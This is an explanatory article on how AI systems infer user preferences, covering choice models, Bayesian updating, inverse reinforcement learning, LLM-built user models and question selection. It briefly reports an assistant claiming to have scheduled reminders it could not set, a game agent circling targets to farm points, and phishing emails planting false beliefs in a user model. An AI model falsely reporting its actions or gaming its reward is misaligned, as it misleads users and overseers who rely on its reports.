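# Inferring what people want: methods, errors, and the risks of a system that tests hypotheses about its users

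## What it means to infer someone's preferences

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence such as their past choices, answers to questions or reactions to something new. A film service does this when it uses a viewer's history to rank titles, and a language-model assistant does it when it guesses how long an answer its user would like. The people whose preferences matter here are the system's principals, the people it acts for: its users, the operator who builds a product on it, and the developer who trained it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "A prefers X to Y". Nobody can observe such an evaluation directly, so the system has to infer it from what the person says and does.

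### Why instructions are not enough

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing down everything people want, which is possible in principle, to drafting a contract. In economics, the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this because the parties fail to foresee circumstances, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. Even a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 omits exceptions that both parties intend, such as not requiring delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

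The same gap appears when a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number for the machine to maximise. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output.

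Instructions often leave out preferences that nearly everyone shares. In an extreme example from Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, a machine with no understanding of human intentions, told to cure cancer, might propose plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a milder example, in which a human mover who is paid by the box walks around a vase in the way, although the contract never mentions vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. They conjecture that machines will similarly need to draw on outside norms. But a system cannot infer from shared norms whether a particular user minds meetings before ten, so it also needs evidence about that user.

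*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes several layers in a request. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably has the further goal of a working program. The same user probably wants the fix in the programming language already in use, but might not mention this background standard even when asked about final goals, so asking more questions would not remove the need for inference.

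### Watching, asking and acting

A system can learn about a person's preferences by observing what they do anyway. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of behavior can serve as evidence if each act is treated as a choice from a set of options. Shoes lined up at the entrance are evidence because someone took the trouble to arrange them. When a person switches a robot off, they have chosen that over letting it continue, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. The set of options is often implicit, so the observer must guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

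A system can also learn a preference through a query, a question it openly asks the person, such as which of two drafts is better. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and otherwise to act on the most plausible reading.

A system can also infer preferences through test actions, which it chooses at least partly to see how the person responds. For example, an assistant might test the hypothesis that its user dislikes early meetings by booking one and checking whether the user moves it. People can tell when they are being asked a question, but they may not realize that an action is a test. Unlike watching, a test action also alters the person's day.

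Designers of current assistants rely heavily on the first two. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour or context. *Deep Personalization* (2026) proposes an assistant that learns by continuously observing its user's activity, so that it can offer help before the user asks. The agent in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) searches a user's past conversations for signs of preference and gives explicit feedback more weight than behavioural patterns, to limit over-interpretation of weak cues. That weighting is a sensible default because a habit can have many causes, but it doesn't settle what the system should do when what a person says conflicts with what they habitually do.

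### What people do, what they say, and what they would endorse

The idea that behaviour reveals preferences comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, which would remove mental states from the theory. On this account, a shopper who buys bundle *a* when bundle *b* was also affordable reveals a preference for *a* over *b*. A consistency condition adds that the same shopper, if their tastes don't change, never buys *b* when *a* is affordable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not adopt Samuelson's definition and continued to treat preferences as mental evaluations. Hausman (2012) also argued that a person's preferences are not simply the ranking implicit in their choices.

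The method remained in use after the definition fell out of favour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumption in recommender systems, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and inverse reinforcement learning. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

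Retirement saving shows why behaviour and preference can come apart. In a lecture on American workplace pension plans, Laibson (2010) gave these participation rates for a typical firm after an employee's first year:

| How the firm presents the choice | Participation |
|---|---|
| Employees must enrol on their own initiative | 40% |
| Employees enrol by ticking a box | 50% |
| Employees must choose one way or the other | 70% |
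| The firm enrols employees unless they opt out | 90% |

Someone who inferred preferences directly from behaviour would conclude that most employees in the first firm do not want to save, and that nearly all employees in the last firm do. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) therefore separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The paper lists five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects spread over time. Much everyday use of software meets at least one of these conditions, if only because people leave default settings alone.

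People's statements can correct what we infer from their behavior. An employee who never enrolled, for example, may explain that she always meant to. But statements can also mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished an agent that follows instructions from one that understands the intention behind them, and pointed out that even a clearly expressed intention may be mistaken.

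What a person would endorse on reflection can differ from both what they do and what they say they want. Someone who opens a video app every night at eleven may say she wants to be asleep by then, but with time to think she might settle on one episode. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target for AI systems, because what people click on may not benefit them or reflect their values. Askell and colleagues apply the reflective standard to dependence on an assistant, noting that a person who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. Usually the person has not done this reflection, so a claim about what they would endorse is a further inference, with less evidence to check it against. A system that overrides a plain request because of such an inference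 risks paternalism.

### From a choice to a belief

A hypothesis is one candidate account of what the person wants, together with a probability. The probability before a new piece of evidence is the prior. The likelihood is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

posterior(H) = prior(H) × likelihood(evidence given H) ÷ total

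The total is the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to 1. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did on average. Evidence that every hypothesis predicts equally well leaves their probabilities unchanged, no matter how much of it the system collects.

The rule needs likelihoods, and these come from a choice model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. The usual one is the noisy-rational model. It treats people as likelier to choose better options, but not certain to:

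P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the expression by its sum over all available options gives a probability. The number β, which is zero or greater, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If a user can accept or decline a meeting, and declining is worth 1 unit more to her, the formula reduces to P(decline) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β)).

| β | Chance that she declines |
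|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 |

At β = 0, her choices are random and carry no information about her preferences. In the limit of infinite β, she always takes the better option, so a single choice rules out every hypothesis under which another option was better. Her choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value between the options, so a careless person with strong preferences can be indistinguishable from a careful person with weak ones.

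The table also shows how strongly a choice supports a hypothesis about her preferences. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors, that declining is better by 1 unit and that accepting is better by 1 unit. After one refusal, the posterior for the first is 0.73 if the system assumes β = 1 and 0.99 if it assumes β = 5. If her true β is 1, she picks the worse option 27% of the time, and a system that assumes β = 5 will treat each of those mistakes as near-proof of the wrong preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference.

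The model is older than its use in AI. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that psychologists and economists know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, after work from 1957 and 1959. For pairs of options, it is also the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) connects it to Luce's axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. This is a strong assumption. If a calendar adds a "propose another time" button, the axiom requires the button to draw the same proportion of users from "accept" as from "decline", but it would probably appeal mostly to people who were about to decline.

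Jeon and colleagues justify the noisy-rational formula by considering a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula is the distribution that fits this description while assuming as little as possible about anything else, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the formula as the standard model in RLHF, where β is normally one fixed number for all feedback. It proposes varying β with context, so that comparisons more prone to bias count for less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts the formula to people who are still finding out what they like by replacing the true value with the person's current estimate of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are often systematic, whereas the noisy-rational formula allows only for noise.

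### A calendar assistant

An invented case puts the pieces together. A calendar assistant observes its user decline three morning meetings, each with the same colleague. Its designer has given it three hypotheses:

- **F**: the user keeps mornings free for focused work.
- **C**: the user avoids this colleague.
- **M**: the user has a recurring medical appointment.

The priors for F, C and M are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance that the user declines one such meeting is 0.8 under F, 0.9 under C and 0.7 under M. Under the choice model with β = 1, this means declining is worth about 1.39, 2.20 and 0.85 units more than accepting. If the three decisions are independent given the hypothesis, the likelihood of three refusals is the cube of the chance of one refusal.

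| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three refusals | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.3072 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.2187 | 0.39 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.0343 | 0.06 |

The products sum to 0.5602, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

The observations have barely separated the hypotheses, because every meeting was both in the morning and with the colleague. F has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.55, and it still leads mostly because it started ahead. With equal priors, C would now lead with 0.46 against 0.32 for F. Each refusal multiplies the odds of C against F by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. C would need six refusals in a row to match F and 25 to pass 0.9, while a single accepted meeting would halve its odds against F, undoing the effect of nearly six refusals. The difference between the hypotheses matters because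 moving the meetings to the afternoon would help a user who guards her mornings, but not one who wants to avoid the colleague.

Two of the three hypotheses, C and M, also concern private matters. The user has told the assistant nothing about her health or her relationship with her colleague, yet it now gives C and M a combined probability of 0.45, up from 0.4. It calculated this with ordinary arithmetic from calendar entries it needs for its job. If it stores "avoids this colleague, 0.39" where her employer can read it, the employer will see a claim about a working relationship that the user never made and that the assistant itself estimates is more likely false than true.

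## Learning from what people do

The calendar assistant compared explanations for a single repeated choice. But much of what people do is a chain of choices in which one step makes sense only because of the next, as when a driver heads away from her office to reach a faster road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such chains, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and computes good behaviour.

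### A commuter and three routes

IRL needs a description of the person's situation: the states she can be in, the actions open to her in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. For a driver, the states are road segments and the actions are turns. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Designers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features, such as minutes and tolls, so that IRL only has to find the weights.

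The procedure is a loop. The system picks candidate weights, works out how someone with those weights would behave, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Take an invented commuter with three routes to work:

| Route | Minutes | Busy junctions | Mornings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 24 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first candidate, she cares only about time, with a penalty of 0.25 per minute. The routes then have rewards of −5, −6 and −7.5, and the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 predicts that she takes A on 69% of mornings. She would cross an average of 3.0 busy junctions per morning, but she actually crossed 1.5, so the next candidate adds a penalty of 0.7 per junction. That candidate predicts too many trips on route C and an average of 24.8 minutes, against 23.8 observed, so the penalty per minute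 has to rise too. The adjustments stop when both predicted averages match the observed ones, at about 0.51 per minute and 1.09 per junction.

| | Observed | Time only | Junctions added | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| Route B | 70% | 25% | 56% | 70% |
| Route C | 10% | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| Average minutes | 23.8 | 21.6 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Average junctions | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

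The ratio of the weights means that she will drive about 2.2 minutes longer to avoid one busy junction. If the city opens a fourth route that takes 22 minutes and has two busy junctions, the final weights predict that she will use it on 39% of mornings and B on 43%. A record of her habits would give no prediction for the new route. But if B also passes her son's school and the model has no feature for that, the system will count a preference about the school as one about junctions.

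### Assuming that the driver is always right

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. When rewards depend only on the state, the condition for optimality is that in every state, the person's action must lead to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to (derived in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The value of a state is the total discounted reward the person can expect from there on.

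Suppose the commuter always took route B. It beats A if avoiding three junctions is worth at least four extra minutes, and it beats C if avoiding one junction is worth at most six. Any value from 1⅓ to 6 minutes per junction therefore explains her behaviour. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, because every route is then optimal.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They resolve it by picking the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. If we fix the penalty for a minute at 1, the margin is widest when each junction counts as 2.5 minutes, which makes A and C both 3.5 units worse than B. However, the 2.5 comes from the rule for breaking ties, since nothing the commuter did favours it over 2 or 5.

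The first two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms require the person's complete policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, the sequences of states and actions a person goes through. All three assume that the behaviour is optimal, and the commuter's real record doesn't fit that assumption. She took each route at least once, so all three routes would have to be equally good, which is only possible if minutes and junctions both have zero weight. Three unusual mornings out of ten would therefore cancel the evidence from the other seven.

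### Allowing for mistakes and doubt

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfection and replaced the single answer with a probability for every candidate reward function. Their choice model applies the noisy-rational formula to each action:

P(action *a* in state *s*, given reward *R*) ∝ exp(α × Q\*(*s*, *a*, *R*))

Here Q\* is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, and α has the same role as β. The system multiplies these probabilities over all the observed actions and applies Bayes' rule. It no longer needs the whole policy, because states in which nobody observed the person contribute no evidence.

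Suppose each minute counts 0.5 against a route for the commuter, and three hypotheses start out equally likely, that a junction counts as much as one, two or three minutes. After the ten mornings, their probabilities are 0.02, 0.73 and 0.25. Her choices nearly rule out one minute but leave three minutes plausible. The earlier fit did not show this because it gave only a single pair of weights.

A designer can also put outside knowledge into the prior. For a task with a goal, the prior can favor reward functions in which a few states have high rewards and most have low ones. For adventure games set in dungeons, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, because when the policy is complete and optimal, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under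 one particular prior.

Another of their results applies when a system must act before it is sure and cannot find out more first. The policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions. For the commuter, a route planner should act as if a junction were as bad as 2.2 extra minutes of travel.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because the system has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it scores, and there are infinitely many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps from one candidate to the next and reuses the previous plan where it can. On random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, it came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the behaviour came from simulated agents, so the experiment doesn't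 show whether people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the computation in each sampling step and extends the approach to continuous spaces.

### Comparing whole routes

Applying the noise separately to each action has an odd effect when routes branch. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. A driver who is indifferent at the first junction takes each road half the time, so the route that stands alone gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The probabilities reflect the layout of the roads as well as her preferences. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) avoided this by applying the formula to complete paths:

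P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Each of the three routes then gets a third. The commuter's table used this version, but the two versions give the same result when there is a single choice between three separate routes.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng had a learner match the demonstrator's average feature totals, such as minutes and junctions per trip. Many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that matches the averages without otherwise favouring any path. This gives the exponential formula.

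Abbeel and Ng showed that their learner performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system built to imitate someone doesn't need to learn their true preferences as long as the imitation works, but a system meant to understand what they want does. An assistant that must handle situations its user has never faced needs this understanding.

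Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They used a road network of over 300,000 segments and described each path with 22 features based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and the destination.

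| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise at each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others, but assuming that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly was enough to get most of its score. It also missed the 90% mark on 47% of trips. It fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the preferences it described may not have matched those of any one driver.

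*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) scaled the approach to hundreds of millions of road states and trips. Its method combines planning that considers only the best route with planning that needs more computation but allows for drivers who don't always choose that route. A planning horizon controls the balance between the two. The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide and describes itself as the largest published real-world study of IRL at the time.

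### Corrections, off switches and an untrodden carpet

Drivers demonstrate whole routes, but people also show what they want when they push a robot's arm aside, choose between two plans or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues fit all of these into the same formula. The designer specifies a choice set, which is the options the person had, and a grounding, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. The reward function doesn't score the press of an off button itself, for example, so the grounding translates it into the robot stopping at that moment.

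| What the person does | Choice set | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories shown | The chosen one has the higher reward |
| Pushes a moving robot | Every push the person could have given | The path bent by this push beats the paths bent by other pushes |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping here beats carrying on |
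| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could have been in | The actions that lead to this state beat those that lead to others |

Suppose a person can press a button to switch a system off. One hypothesis is that stopping is better than carrying on by 2 units, and another is that it is worse by 1 unit. With β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so one press multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by about 3.3.

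The state of a room is subtler evidence, since the robot sees only the result of what people did. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too. But the carpet would look the same if nobody had needed to come this way, so the inference depends on what the designer assumes people were doing beforehand.

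Choice sets also help a robot interpret instructions. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. The same reasoning applies to praise and punishment. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over what the robot did, because they cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner based on how well it did compared with what they expected.

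The system can combine several signals by multiplying their likelihoods, as the calendar assistant did with three refusals, but only if the signals are independent given the reward function. A person who pushes a robot away and then switches it off may have switched it off because the push failed. The two signals are then partly the same evidence, and multiplying their likelihoods counts that evidence twice. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of signal a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

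### Hypotheses written by a language model

All these methods need someone to list the states, options and features in advance. That is feasible for roads, but no designer could list the features of a week of email, half-finished documents and messages to friends. Language models can get around this by writing hypotheses in ordinary sentences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called a general user model, or GUM. It observes what a person does on a computer and keeps a list of propositions about them, each with a confidence score. While Shaikh was writing the paper, his own GUM gave a score of 0.8 to the proposition that he was working on the section about GUMs and 0.5 to the proposition that he was struggling with their technical evaluation.

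The process starts with observation. When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a vision-language model turns it into text, including a description of what the user did over up to ten frames. A second observer collects notifications. An audit module, described below, then blocks or passes on each observation.

For each observation that passes, a language model first explains what the evidence suggests about the user. If the screenshots show someone switching between a paper draft and an ice cream video, it might write that the user seems distracted. The model then writes a proposition ("User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing") and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues ask the model for a rating because the probabilities it assigns to its own words tend to be overconfident. They acknowledge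 that a proposition may be speculative. For example, a wedding invitation on the screen supports "is invited to the wedding" with confidence 1.0, but "needs to buy or rent a suit" with only 0.4.

Next, the system retrieves earlier propositions that may concern the same matter. A keyword search ranks them, favouring recent entries and limiting repetition, and a language model labels each result identical, similar or unrelated. Each proposition has its own decay score, since "is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "is a PhD student". One passage in the paper gives the lasting fact the higher score, but the retrieval formula makes higher-scored propositions fade faster, so anyone rebuilding the system should check the score's direction.

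Finally, the model rewrites related propositions using the new evidence. In the paper's example, the user later messages ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The old and new propositions each have a confidence of 6 out of 10, and the model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower a proposition's confidence. Propositions that fall to zero stay in the record but no longer appear in searches by default. The user can edit or delete any proposition.

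The revision step stands in for Bayes' rule, but the system never computes a likelihood. Shaikh and colleagues say only that a language model's use of the material in its prompt can be "loosely interpreted as Bayesian updates". The jump from two sixes to a ten shows what can go wrong, because two incidents are weak evidence for certainty about a regular habit. Finding out whether the scores mean anything therefore requires comparing them with the truth.

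### How accurate the propositions were

In the first study, 18 participants each ran a GUM on their last 200 emails. They then judged ten propositions from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions, one without retrieval and one without retrieval or revision. Both studies used Llama 3.3, and the later one also used Qwen 2.5 VL for screenshots. These are open models from around the start of 2025, so the error rates apply to models of that generation.

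| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| No retrieval or revision | 74% | no scores given | 42% |

Retrieval and revision did not significantly improve the accuracy of the propositions. They did improve the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. Participants also preferred the full system's propositions in direct comparisons.

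Shaikh and colleagues describe the full system as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Propositions with a confidence of 10 were all correct in this study, and most of the error came from scores that were too low. But a forecaster who knew only that 76% of propositions were true, and gave each one a confidence of 0.76, would have scored about 0.18. The individual scores therefore added very little information beyond the overall accuracy rate. A builder could reasonably act on the highest scores, but would need to recalibrate the scores before treating a 0.5 as an even chance.

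Some errors arose because an inbox shows only part of a person's life. GUMs put too much weight on one hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said that the emails on that account were not representative. Other participants were uncomfortable with propositions that were true. For example, one GUM had inferred from delivery emails that its user valued convenience and was willing to pay for it.

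### The audit module

The audit module applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For each observation, the GUM retrieves what it has stored about the user's sharing habits, and the language model answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether it should go to the model. For example, a professor might often email colleagues about teaching and then type a password into a bank's website. The module would block that observation because the GUM has no record of him sharing credentials.

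In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions (3.9%) as privacy violations. None of the propositions contained a card number, phone number or address word for word. One participant objected to propositions that named friends. Another, who flagged three violations, found that the GUM had mistaken a phishing email for a sign of the user's interests and given the result fairly high confidence. An attacker could exploit this by sending messages designed to plant false propositions in someone's user model. The 3.9% counts only propositions that the module let through, so it doesn't measure how much harmless material the module blocks.

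The design has two further weaknesses. First, it infers what a user would allow from what the user has already shared. In a later study, the GUM stored inferences about sensitive topics because one participant had discussed those topics with other people, and this made her uneasy. She wanted a stricter standard than her own behaviour implied, and a way to audit the audit module. Second, the module filters observations before the system draws conclusions from them. In the calendar example, every entry was an ordinary meeting, and the sensitive claim about a colleague appeared only in the system's conclusions, so a filter at this point would have missed it.

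### An assistant that acts on its guesses

Shaikh and colleagues then built Gumbo, an assistant that uses a GUM to offer help nobody has asked for. For each possible suggestion, the language model estimates the probability *P* that the user would value it, the benefit *B* if so, the cost *F* of an unwanted interruption and the cost *M* of staying silent when help was wanted. Gumbo interrupts when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of silence, which simplifies to:

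*P* > *F* ÷ (*B* + *F* + *M*)

With a benefit of 6, an interruption cost of 3 and a silence cost of 1, Gumbo would make a suggestion whenever *P* exceeds 0.3. The language model guesses every number in the rule. The rule also considers each suggestion separately, and in practice it let through too many, so the designers capped them at one per minute.

Five people ran Gumbo for five days. It only observed for the first 24 hours, then began making suggestions. Participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every proposition an uninformative confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues again attribute the error to underconfidence, which is the safer direction for an assistant that acts unasked. Still, the good calibration reported for email did not hold for screen activity.

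Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One received a moving plan that accounted for her budget, her roommate and her worries about the move, even though half of her conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another liked planning his own travel, so Gumbo offered ideas for his honeymoon and left the planning to him. About 21% of suggestions were good ideas that Gumbo executed poorly, and it told one user that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. It also suggested tasks that people had already finished or were finishing.

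The study had only five participants, all of whom the authors knew directly or through an acquaintance, so it shows that such an assistant can be useful but not how often it would be. Two participants wanted to keep it running. One of them said she would rather not see its judgements of her abilities, even true ones, and suggested that it check with the user when its confidence was low. She said she would have been happier if it had asked how well she knew PowerPoint before giving her advice.

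## Choosing which questions to ask

One participant wished that Gumbo had asked about her PowerPoint skills instead of guessing. One answer can replace many observations. The calendar user, for example, could say in a sentence whether she is avoiding her colleague. But she might not want to, and every question takes some of her attention. A system therefore has to decide which question would help most and whether it is worth asking.

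### How much an answer would tell the system

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the hypotheses. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy that a query should bring. The system doesn't know which answer it will get, so it works out the entropy that each answer would leave and weights it by the chance of that answer:

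expected information gain = entropy now − Σ P(answer) × entropy after that answer

After three refusals, the calendar assistant still had three hypotheses: F (the user wants her mornings free), C (she avoids the colleague) and M (she has a medical appointment). Suppose it considers asking, "Shall I keep your mornings free?" She would say yes with probability 0.95 under F and 0.6 under C or M, since free mornings would also get her out of these meetings.

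| | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this answer | | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| F | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| M | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The entropy after asking averages 1.11 bits, so the question yields about 0.14 bits of information. That is low because she would probably say yes whatever her reason.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

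expected information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the hypothesis is known

A good question is one whose answer the system cannot predict now but could predict if it knew what the person wanted. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, in which the player has to identify a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the player knew who the person was, so the question yields 0.80 bits of information. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who the person was would hardly help the player predict the answer, so the question yields only 0.01 bits. A system that picks the question with the least predictable answer would rate the two almost equally.

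### How much an answer would change its decision

Learning something is only useful to the calendar assistant if it might then do something different. The value of information measures how much better its next decision becomes, on average, for having asked:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × *V*(after that answer) − *V*(now)

Here *V* is the expected value of the best action under the current probabilities. Suppose that blocking out the user's mornings is worth +10 under F and −5 otherwise, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Blocking them now has an expected value of 3.23. After a "yes" this rises to 4.87. After a "no" it falls to −3.02, so the assistant would do nothing and get 0. The average over both answers is 3.85, which makes the query worth about 0.63. The assistant should ask only if the harm of interrupting her is less than 0.63 on the same scale. Even knowing her reason for certain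 would be worth only 2.26, so no question about these three hypotheses can justify an interruption that does more harm than that.

Suppose the loss from an unwanted block is 1 instead of 5, perhaps because she can remove it with a click. Blocking would still have an expected value of 0.45 after a "no", so the assistant would block her mornings whatever she said. The query would therefore have no value, even though it would still yield 0.14 bits of information.

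The two measures can also rank questions differently. With the original costs, the assistant could ask, "Do you have a regular medical appointment in the mornings?" If she answers truthfully, the question yields 0.33 bits, more than twice as much as the first query. But it is worth 0.31, about half the value of the first query, because only a "yes" would change the plan, and that answer has a 6% chance.

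Information gain makes more sense when a system doesn't yet know what decisions it will face. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* is an untested proposal for an interviewer whose results would serve any later task that depends on personality. The method would train a language model on many people's answers to psychological tests, search for the sequences of questions that identify each respondent most quickly, and then train the model to interview by imitating those sequences. The resulting interviewer would be good at distinguishing one person from everyone else, but a calendar assistant needs to know far less about its user than that.

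### From comparisons to conversations

Before language models could write questions, a common way to ask about preferences was to show someone two options and record which they chose. RLHF still relies on such comparisons. A comparison yields at most 1 bit of information, and usually less because people make mistakes. If option A is equally likely to be better or worse than option B by 1 unit, the noisy-rational formula gives 0.16 bits per comparison at β = 1 and 0.94 at β = 5.

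Active learning gets more from each answer by asking the person to label the most informative example in a fixed pool, but the system can only ask about examples in that pool. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, removed that limit by letting GPT-4 write the questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They recruited 388 people and tested three topics: which articles to recommend to someone, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes, using invented examples, yes-or-no questions or open questions. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it.

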